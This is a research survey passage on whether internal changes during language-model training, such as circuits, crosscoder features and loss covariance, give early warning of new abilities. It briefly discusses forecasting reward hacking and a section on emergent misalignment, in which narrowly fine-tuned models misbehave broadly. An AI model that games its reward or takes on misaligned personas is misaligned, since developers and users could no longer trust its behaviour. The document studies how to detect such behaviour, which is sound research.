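The long leads, those of more than half the emergence time, have two explanations. The first is that part of the solution existed but something stopped it from affecting the outputs. In modular addition, the circuit grew for thousands of epochs while the memorised solution interfered with its answers. Factual recall is probably another such case, although its lead has no exact figure. The attention patterns improved while the model still had few stored facts for them to retrieve.

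The long leads for effective dimension and RankMe are less informative. Both measures fall early in nearly every run, so the length of the lead mostly depends on how late the ability appears.

Leads tend to be short when the precursor is one part of a mechanism and the other parts follow soon afterwards, as with the previous-token head and syntactic attention. The lead for ILDR is short simply because accuracy was already rising during most of it.

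When the internal change and the ability appeared together, researchers were usually tracking a nearly complete mechanism, and nothing prevented it from improving the outputs. Modular addition also fits this pattern, since its lead over the first fall in test loss is zero when measured from the end of circuit formation. The length of a lead therefore seems to depend at least as much on which stage of a mechanism researchers measure as on which ability they study.

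### Moving the threshold from 90% to 10%

One of Golwala's multiplication runs shows how much the behavioural threshold matters. The ILDR flag came at step 3,900. Accuracy was 7.1% at step 4,100 and passed 95% at step 5,900. If accuracy followed a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve between those two points, then

log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

rose in a straight line, from −2.57 to 2.94 over 1,800 steps. The curve crosses 10% at about step 4,220 and 90% at about step 5,660.

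| Definition of emergence | Emergence time | Lead | Share of emergence time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accuracy | 5,660 | 1,760 steps | 31% |
| 10% accuracy | 4,220 | 320 steps | 8% |

Changing the threshold removes more than four-fifths of the lead. This run also had the longest lead of the five for which Golwala gave such figures. In the other four, a 10% threshold would leave a lead of under 200 steps, whatever the shape of the curve.

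Lowering the accuracy threshold from 90% to 10% shortens the lead by the time accuracy takes to rise from 10% to 90%, which is about 1,430 steps here. A lead is robust to the choice of threshold only if it is much longer than this rise. Studies would be easier to compare if they reported both the lead and the length of the rise.

The order of two events can stay the same when the threshold changes, even if the lead is uninformative. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, the February version of Billa's study, RankMe reached its low point very early, before accuracy on any hard task reached the threshold, whether that threshold was 30% or 70%.

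The lead time depends just as much on the choice of internal threshold. Kazanskii's effective dimension gives a lead of hundreds of thousands of steps if the signal is its first fall to half the initial value, but little or none if the signal is the sharp collapse near grokking.

Internal measures can also hide gradual progress, much as exact-match accuracy does. An attention head turns scores into attention by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Suppose one position has a score advantage of *s* over 999 others with equal scores. Its share of the attention is

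*e*^*s* / (*e*^*s* + 999).

If a token competes for attention with 1,000 others that have equal scores, it gets only 2% of the attention when its score is 3 higher than theirs, but 52% when its score is 7 higher. A steadily growing score would therefore produce a sudden change in attention. Some of the changes in Pythia that look simultaneous might show a lead if researchers tracked the scores.

### Checkpoints and the pace of training

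Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. If a precursor always appears at 84% of the emergence time, as the previous-token alarm did in small models, it leads the ability by 16% of that time. This lead exceeds 1,000 steps only for abilities that emerge after about step 6,400. For abilities that emerge earlier, both events can fall between the same two checkpoints and look simultaneous.

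Sparse checkpoints can also make a lead look longer than it is. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports that the OLMo-2 model had the previous-token head but could not yet copy at 1 billion training tokens, and that it could copy at the 21-billion-token checkpoint. The actual lead could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to almost 21 billion tokens.

The lead in training steps also depends on the pace of training. In Howe's runs, halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the lead, but the alarm still came at a similar fraction of the emergence time. Expressing the lead as a fraction of the emergence time is therefore better for comparing runs of the same task. It is less useful for comparing different tasks, because an early event has a large fractional lead whenever the ability is slow to appear.

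Training progress can also be measured by something other than step count. Chen and colleagues found that the abrupt changes in BERT remained when they plotted training against the overall size of the weights, which shows that the jumps did not come from using steps as the scale. Weight size would be a confusing measure for grokking, though, because the weights can grow and then shrink.

### Variation between seeds

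van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied fifty Pythia runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. The seeds changed both the initial weights and how the training text was shuffled into batches. Training was mostly consistent across seeds. Benchmark accuracy improved most after step 1,000, and linear probes for grammar and meaning began to improve at about the same point. Only two runs stood out as outliers in final accuracy. Both were at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss.

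This seems to conflict with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that the same ability could appear at very different times, or never, depending on the seed. They used the same five model sizes with ten seeds each, presumably the same runs. But they tested individual prompts, whereas the benchmarks average over many questions.

Another result from van der Wal and colleagues supports this explanation. They compared the answers of models with different seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000. Two runs can therefore have similar accuracy while getting different questions right. The accuracy comparison also used only one checkpoint every 10,000 steps after step 3,000, so it could have missed substantial differences in timing.

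The lead time in one run may be a poor predictor of the lead time in the next, especially for a narrow ability. Several rows in the table, including the one for logical deduction, depend on single runs. The timing may differ even between runs with the same seed. With seed 42 and apparently the same settings, Golwala's multiplication network passed 95% accuracy at step 5,000 in one experiment and step 6,400 in another.

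Variation between seeds also provides a way to judge whether a lead is informative. A useful signal should reduce an observer's uncertainty about when the ability will emerge.

- In Howe's 30 runs, copying emerged anywhere from step 5,650 to step 7,400, a range of 1,750 steps. The forecast intervals after the alarm were typically 300 steps wide.
- In Golwala's eight multiplication runs, the emergence times had a standard deviation of about 470 steps. The leads had a standard deviation of 250, so the flag removed nearly half of the spread.
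- In Kazanskii's runs, effective dimension halved at much the same time whether grokking came early or late, so it hardly narrowed the range at all.

By this standard, the 975-step lead is the most useful of the three and the 264,300-step lead the least.

### What remains against a continuous metric

A stricter test is whether the internal signal comes before the best available measure of the outputs. Induction heads have no clear lead by this test, because the correct token's rank improved at about the same time as their attention scores. The local learning coefficient has little or no lead in modular addition, because it closely followed the loss on unseen examples.

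Most of RankMe's lead also disappears when it is measured against the log-probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. Billa found that this log-probability reached the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. The model with 85 million weights reached 50% accuracy on middle-level remainder problems at step 3,600, so its log-probability reached the midpoint between steps 240 and 1,200, during the collapse or shortly after it. RankMe's lead is therefore at most about 1,000 steps over log-probability, compared with at least 2,600 over accuracy, and could be negative.

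Whether syntactic attention comes before a change in the outputs depends on which change is measured. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, it formed before BERT's grammar improved, even on continuous scores, but not before the model's overall loss fell.

The lead in modular addition remains when behaviour is measured by a continuous loss, because the 8,000 epochs are counted up to the first fall in that loss. Factual recall also shows a lead by this measure, since the attention patterns improved while the loss was nearly flat. In the solvable parity network, the expected loss changes early, but an ordinary test set would be far too small to detect the change.

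Howe's copying runs show that an early change in behaviour cannot always replace an internal signal. The models' copying advantage began to rise gradually before the main jump, but the timing of this early rise had almost no relationship with when copying emerged (a rank correlation of −0.03). The order in which the runs triggered the previous-token alarm matched the order in which copying emerged almost perfectly. This is some of the best evidence that internal measurements can add information, although it comes from one ability in small models.

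### Signals found in hindsight

Barez and colleagues concluded that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes leading to changes in behaviour are retrospective. They say early-warning signals need prospective tests before anyone can rely on them. The prospective work they cite on this point concerns a narrower problem, forecasting which training passages a model will memorise.

The cases here mostly support them. Nine of the table's twelve rows describe signals that researchers identified or interpreted after they knew the outcome. The parity signal is an exception only because the solution is known from theory in advance. Golwala chose the ILDR threshold using one trial seed and then kept it fixed, which is a modest prospective test. Howe's blind forecasts are the clearest exception, because Howe published the rule before training the models used to test it.

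The retrospective signals differ in how much hindsight they require. Researchers could compute excluded loss only after training, because it uses the key frequencies from the same trained network. They could have computed effective dimension or RankMe during a first run, but they would not have known which value should count as a warning. Researchers could fairly easily test these two measures prospectively by choosing the threshold and writing down the predicted delay before training new networks.

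Identifying the timing only in hindsight does not weaken the experiments on cause. For example, the suppression experiment by Chen and colleagues is evidence that syntactic attention matters for grammar, even though nobody used it to make a forecast.

Researchers in developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms during training, regard training and test performance as lagging indicators of a transition. In their early experience, the local learning coefficient seemed to detect transitions earlier than performance did, for example in toy networks that store more features than they have dimensions. But they did not know whether it could detect a structure just as it began to form. One researcher guessed that this might be unnecessary, because the information needed to understand a structure is probably present at the transition itself.

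That could well be right if the goal is to understand a mechanism, but a warning has to come before the transition.

A more hopeful conjecture is that the gradient points partly towards the eventual algorithm long before the algorithm affects the outputs. This is provably true for sparse parity, but the signal is so faint that an observer would need very many examples to detect it, and would have to know that it was worth measuring.

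### How the choice of cases affects the leads

Researchers usually start from an ability they know emerged abruptly, then look for an earlier internal change. Billa screened seven additional benchmarks to find one that Pythia 2.8B learned late. Muckatira and colleagues kept 5 of 67 grammatical phenomena, and Lin and Wang kept 24 of 508 sparse-parity runs. Selecting cases this way is sensible for studying delayed learning, but it makes the lead times unrepresentative.

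Choosing cases with long plateaus makes the lead times longer, because more time then passes between any early event in training and the appearance of the ability. It also leaves out abilities that improve from the start, which may have no lead time. Du and colleagues found steady improvement on eight of their twelve benchmarks, so a study of only the other four would misrepresent how often models have hidden progress.

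Studying only cases where the ability appeared also hides false alarms. If a structure forms in a hundred runs and the ability follows in ten, a study of those ten will show that the structure always came first. The false alarms in Howe's second artificial language were visible only because Howe deliberately trained models that could not learn to copy.

Researchers could use the fifty Pythia runs to look for such failures with less compute. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of every size stayed at chance on four of the eight multiple-choice benchmarks they used. Baherwani and colleagues found that some of the smaller models never learned to continue the repeated number sequence, while others of the same size did. Researchers could search the saved checkpoints of the unsuccessful runs for any proposed precursor, without training a new model.

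## Capabilities nobody anticipated

Researchers found most of these precursors by starting from an ability they already knew about and working backwards. This approach can't give warning of an ability that nobody has thought of.

An ability nobody has named is a harder problem than a named one whose mechanism is unknown. If an ability has a name, researchers can write a test for it, find when it emerged and look for anything that changed earlier. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a forecast of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the score it is trained to maximise. The forecast used general diagnostics, such as how varied the model's outputs were. About 82% of the time, it gave a higher risk to a case that led to reward hacking than to one that did not.

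If nobody has anticipated an ability, there is no test for it, so researchers can't measure when it emerged or how long before that an internal change appeared. They have to detect the change without knowing what it is for, then work out which ability it belongs to. Some simple signals, such as weight movement in sparse parity and Howe's label-free indicator for grokking, don't require researchers to specify an ability in advance. But weights also move when there is nothing to learn, and Howe's indicator failed when retested.

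### Matching features across checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and don't have to choose them in advance. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. But autoencoders trained separately on different checkpoints learn different dictionaries, which makes it hard to follow one feature through training.

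A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single dictionary for several checkpoints. If *x*_c is the activation for a token at checkpoint *c*, the crosscoder computes one shared list of feature strengths,

*f* = ReLU(Σ_c *E*_c *x*_c + *b*),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activation as

*x̂*_c = *D*_c *f* + *b*_c.

Training adjusts the matrices *E*_c and *D*_c to make the reconstructions accurate while using few features. Each *D*_c contains a direction for each feature. If a feature's direction has almost no length at an early checkpoint and a substantial length at a later one, the feature formed between the two.

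Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on three language models with about a billion weights each. They also estimated how much deleting each feature would change the model's preference for the correct verb in subject-verb agreement. The table shows how the importance of four features in Pythia 1B was divided among three checkpoints:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
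|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied more on features for particular words and word endings, and later more on features for whole grammatical classes. Its accuracy on grammatical agreement rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed roughly level while the features kept changing.

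The features therefore changed alongside accuracy and after it, and the study provides no evidence that they changed first. It was not designed to provide such evidence, because Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations had already shifted. The late changes would also be a problem for an alarm based on new features, because they might belong to an ability that the agreement test does not measure or be a new way of doing the same thing.

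Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders, and found that most features begin to form around one point in training, while more complex features form later. They also report causal links between the features' development and performance on tasks. But that point, like the early collapse in RankMe, comes before too many abilities to indicate which one is next. The later, more complex features seem better candidates for warning of a specific ability.

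He and colleagues built a crosscoder that needs no text. They applied it to the readout, the weights that turn final activations into token scores, at 32 checkpoints. They looked for a period when several kinds of change peaked together, such as features growing and their directions rotating. In three Pythia models, this happened between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In the same period, the readout began to separate broad categories of words, such as animals.

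Pythia's answers on simple agreement sentences also improved between steps 512 and 1,000, so the reorganisation coincided with a change in behaviour, as one would expect of the last component before the output. An observer could not have recognised this period at the time, because the method identifies it by comparing it with the rest of training.

### Features that form early and last

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million weights, and matched features that responded to the same tokens. They found 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger that persisted through most of training, and call these carriers. By step 1,000, 37 of the smaller model's carriers and 29 of the larger model's already existed.

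The carriers matter to the finished model. Deleting all of them raised the smaller model's loss by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 for deleting a similar number of less persistent features at the same level of the feature hierarchy. But the carriers' early dates are partly a result of how they were defined. A carrier had to be stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start, so a feature that formed after step 40,000 could not qualify.

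Stecher and colleagues suggest that the model's carriers are fixed long before it predicts well. At step 1,000, the smaller model's loss was still above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training. However, guessing evenly among roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the model had probably made more than half of its eventual improvement by then. The carriers therefore did not come before a large change in the model's outputs.

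Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) seem at first to have found the opposite in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They trained an autoencoder on the final checkpoint of Pythia 12B and applied it to earlier ones. Fewer than 3% of the autoencoder's concepts were active during the first 1,000 training steps. The share later fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps.

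Part of the disagreement probably comes from using a dictionary trained on the final checkpoint. Stecher and colleagues found that the tokens a carrier responds to are largely settled by step 1,000, while its direction keeps changing for most of training. Such a dictionary can therefore miss a feature that exists earlier in training but points in a different direction. The curve that Sawmya and colleagues measured may show when the model's activations came to resemble their final form rather than when the concepts first appeared.

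### A circuit that nobody was looking for

The local learning coefficient, which reflects how many nearby weight settings do almost as well as the current ones, led researchers to a circuit that nobody had described. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* introduces two refinements. One varies only the weights of a single attention head, and the other measures the loss on a chosen kind of text. In both cases, the researchers disturb the weights many times and compute

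estimate = *nβ* × (average loss after the disturbances − current loss),

where *n* is the number of text samples and *β* is a constant that affects how strongly the loss limits the disturbances.

Researchers tracked every attention head in a two-layer, attention-only language model through training. An algorithm grouped the heads by the shape of their curves over training, without being told what any head did, and the groups matched the heads' functions. For example, induction heads fell into one group and heads that predict multigrams into another. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps, such as an opening bracket and its closing partner.

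The new circuit came from an unexpected curve:

1. The researchers generated text with a one-layer model, which can predict only the simpler multigrams. They used this text to estimate how much each head in the two-layer model knew about simple multigrams.
2. At about the stage when previous-token heads form, this estimate began to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer. This was surprising, because deleting those heads still damaged multigram prediction.
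3. The researchers looked at what one of these heads did at different times. At step 8,500 it helped with one set of multigrams, but by the end of training it mattered most for closing brackets, as did a head in the second layer.
4. They disrupted only the information that the first-layer heads passed to that second-layer head. At about the time the curves had suggested, this began to increase the loss on nested brackets.

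The first-layer heads had stopped predicting some simple multigrams and begun to provide input to the second layer. An internal measurement led the researchers to this mechanism before they had identified its function. But the coefficient changed at about the same time as the heads' role, so this is not evidence that internal changes come before changes in behaviour. The researchers also already suspected that heads would start to coordinate around that stage. Barez and colleagues note that the method takes a lot of computation and has so far been demonstrated only on toy models.

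The researchers also used the refined coefficient to make a small prediction about what one induction head does. Two induction heads had nearly equal values on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. The researchers inferred that this head specialised in patterns common in code. When they deleted it, the model's worst-affected predictions did tend to involve punctuation and special characters.

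### Sudden changes hidden in the total loss

A smooth loss curve can hide sudden improvements on particular examples. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for these improvements with a method called POLCA. For each example, they split the change in loss between neighbouring checkpoints into contributions from different directions of weight movement. To a first approximation, direction *b* contributes

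(*b* · gradient of the example's loss) × (*b* · change in the weights).

POLCA adds a correction for curvature. If movement in one direction lowers an example's loss by 0.03 and movement in another raises it by 0.02, the example's total loss falls by only 0.01, which hides both changes. POLCA then groups examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

They tested this on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, where some digits of the answer depend on a carry. They counted a breakthrough as hidden if it began after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss was nearly flat.

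| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

The first column of results makes any method that produces many groups look better than it is, because a small group can consist mostly of carries by chance. Still, one of the two most important directions gave a group that was 90% carries, which is harder to attribute to chance.

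The researchers also applied POLCA to a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, where they had no list of skills to recover. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

POLCA does not need a target capability chosen in advance, but it does not detect an internal change before behaviour changes. It splits the change in the model's ordinary loss into parts, which gives a more detailed view of behaviour. It also needs data from the whole training run, because it groups complete loss curves and discards directions that did not lower the average loss by the end. To use it as a warning, researchers would have to show that groups found partway through a run predict what the model learns later.

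### Losses that start to move together

Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, propose a signal meant to work during training. They record the loss on each of a fixed set of probe examples over a sliding window of training steps, and calculate how strongly each pair of losses varies together. The eigenvalues of the resulting table measure the size of each independent pattern of variation. Their main signal is the variance of these eigenvalues, which they call the spectral heat capacity. They combine it with the participation ratio, which uses the same formula as Kazanskii's effective dimension. With four probe examples whose losses each have a variance of 1, the extremes are:

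| Losses on the four examples | Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary independently | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Move in lockstep | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |

A blog post explaining the preprint, *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, argues that losses on different examples should start moving together before a new ability appears. A general ability affects many examples at once, so some direction of change in the weights must shift all their losses together. During training, the weights start to move back and forth along this direction before they have moved far enough for the ability to work. The losses then fluctuate together without necessarily falling.

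The theory borrows from physics. If a system returns to its resting point with a force proportional to *k*, its recovery time after a disturbance and the variance of its random fluctuations are both proportional to 1/*k*. When *k* gradually falls to a quarter of its value, both quadruple, which warns that the resting point is about to disappear. Hennick and Corlouer prove that their signal gives early warning of such transitions. Other transitions are jumps between two stable states, neither of which has to weaken first. According to the post, early detection is generally impossible for these, though an observer might detect the first small seed of the new state.

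Hennick and Corlouer tested the signal on simple linear networks, grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment. The post reports that it worked as an early warning in basically all of these settings without tuning. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew what each transition was and when it happened. The post also gives no lead times or false-alarm rates, and frequent false alarms were a serious weakness of the output-based signal that Wang and colleagues tested during grokking. A commenter on the post asked whether losses would also start to move together when a model learns a skill gradually, in which case the signal would not be specific to sudden transitions.

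Like POLCA, this signal comes from a model's losses and not from its internals. Its advantage for unnamed abilities is that the leading eigenvectors show which probe examples are moving together, which hints at what the model is learning. But the probe set has to include examples that the new ability affects. According to the post, this limitation applies to any interpretable method of detecting transitions. Crosscoders trained on activations also depend on the text that researchers run through the model, because a feature that this text never activates will not appear in the dictionary.

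### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment surprised the researchers who discovered it. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start to misbehave on unrelated questions. This is more a tendency than a capability, but it is a good test of whether internal signals could reveal something nobody expected.

Barez and colleagues cite evidence that persona features, which are linked to a type of character, predict whether a fine-tuned model will show emergent misalignment. They also cite signals that predict a model's alignment before fine-tuning begins. These findings could help developers screen models or training data, but they do not by themselves establish that an internal change came first. A persona feature could predict which models misbehave even if it changes at the same step as their answers. A signal available before fine-tuning must come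 from the starting model or the data, so it is not a change that happened during fine-tuning.

Varying the share of bad examples raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a persona feature becomes more active when 10% of the examples are bad, but misbehaviour shows up only at 40%. The feature would be a more sensitive test, but this comparison between separate fine-tuned models would not show that it changes first within one run. The behavioural test might also be too small. If a model misbehaves in one answer out of 500, a test of 100 answers will miss it 82% of the time. To measure how much earlier the feature changes, if at all, researchers would need frequent checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run and would have to compare the feature with the probability of bad answers instead of a count of them.

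Hennick and Corlouer's test comes closer to this, because their signal tracks a model during training. But they already knew about emergent misalignment, so they could choose probe examples that reveal it. Before that discovery, someone fine-tuning a model on code would probably have probed it with code too and might have seen nothing unusual. Persona features may be easier to monitor on varied text, but researchers had to learn about the problem before they knew which of a model's many features to watch.

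### Do the known cases generalise?

The best reason to expect internal changes before an ability appears, even one nobody has named, is that complex abilities have parts. A model cannot match a token to its earlier context until information about previous tokens is available, and it can hardly store facts about people until it attends to their names. Kangaslahti and colleagues argue more generally that if one concept depends on another, the two must appear at different times. The experiments that supplied a part in advance support this, since they often shortened or removed the plateau.

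Internal changes do not guarantee useful early warning of a new capability. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, the parts of the induction circuit depended on one another and developed at around the same time. When a part forms much earlier, it is often because it already helps with something else. The model's outputs have then changed as well, in a way that may have little to do with the later capability.

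The main argument against relying on the pattern is that many abilities share the same parts. Previous-token heads help with common phrases as well as copying. Barez and colleagues describe induction heads that later turn into a different kind of head, which is mainly responsible for learning from a few examples in the prompt. Someone who saw induction heads form would have had little reason to predict this second use. Stecher and colleagues found that by the end of training, 64% of the smaller model's active features had links to its carriers, so we can learn little about any one ability from them.

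Suppose a part forms in 90 of 100 training runs, and an ability that requires it appears in 10 of those 90. Seeing the part raises the probability of the ability only from 10% to about 11%. Seeing the particular combination of parts that produces the ability would be more informative, but an observer who has not anticipated the ability does not know which combination to look for.

Internal changes could come before most complex abilities appear in behaviour, even if developers can rarely tell from the changes which ability is coming. Such an unspecific signal might still help developers decide when to run more tests, provided that it did not appear constantly.

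### Detecting a change before naming the ability

None of these studies detected an internal change during a training run and then identified a previously unnamed ability when it appeared. The multigram circuit is the closest case, because the unexpected measurement came before the explanation, but the researchers worked from saved checkpoints. In the Wikipedia experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues also described their groups only after finding them, again using data from the whole run.

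A direct test would need two teams:

1. During training, one team monitors the model on varied text without any list of abilities. It records the date of every change it detects and the examples most affected.
2. The other team, without seeing those records, tests the checkpoints on as many tasks as possible and dates each ability that appears.
3. Afterwards, they count how many changes came before an ability that involves the same kind of examples, and how many led to nothing.

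Early changes come before almost every ability, so a useful control would shuffle the sets of affected examples among the recorded changes and count the matches again. If the shuffled records matched as many abilities as the real ones, the changes would not help predict which ability was coming.
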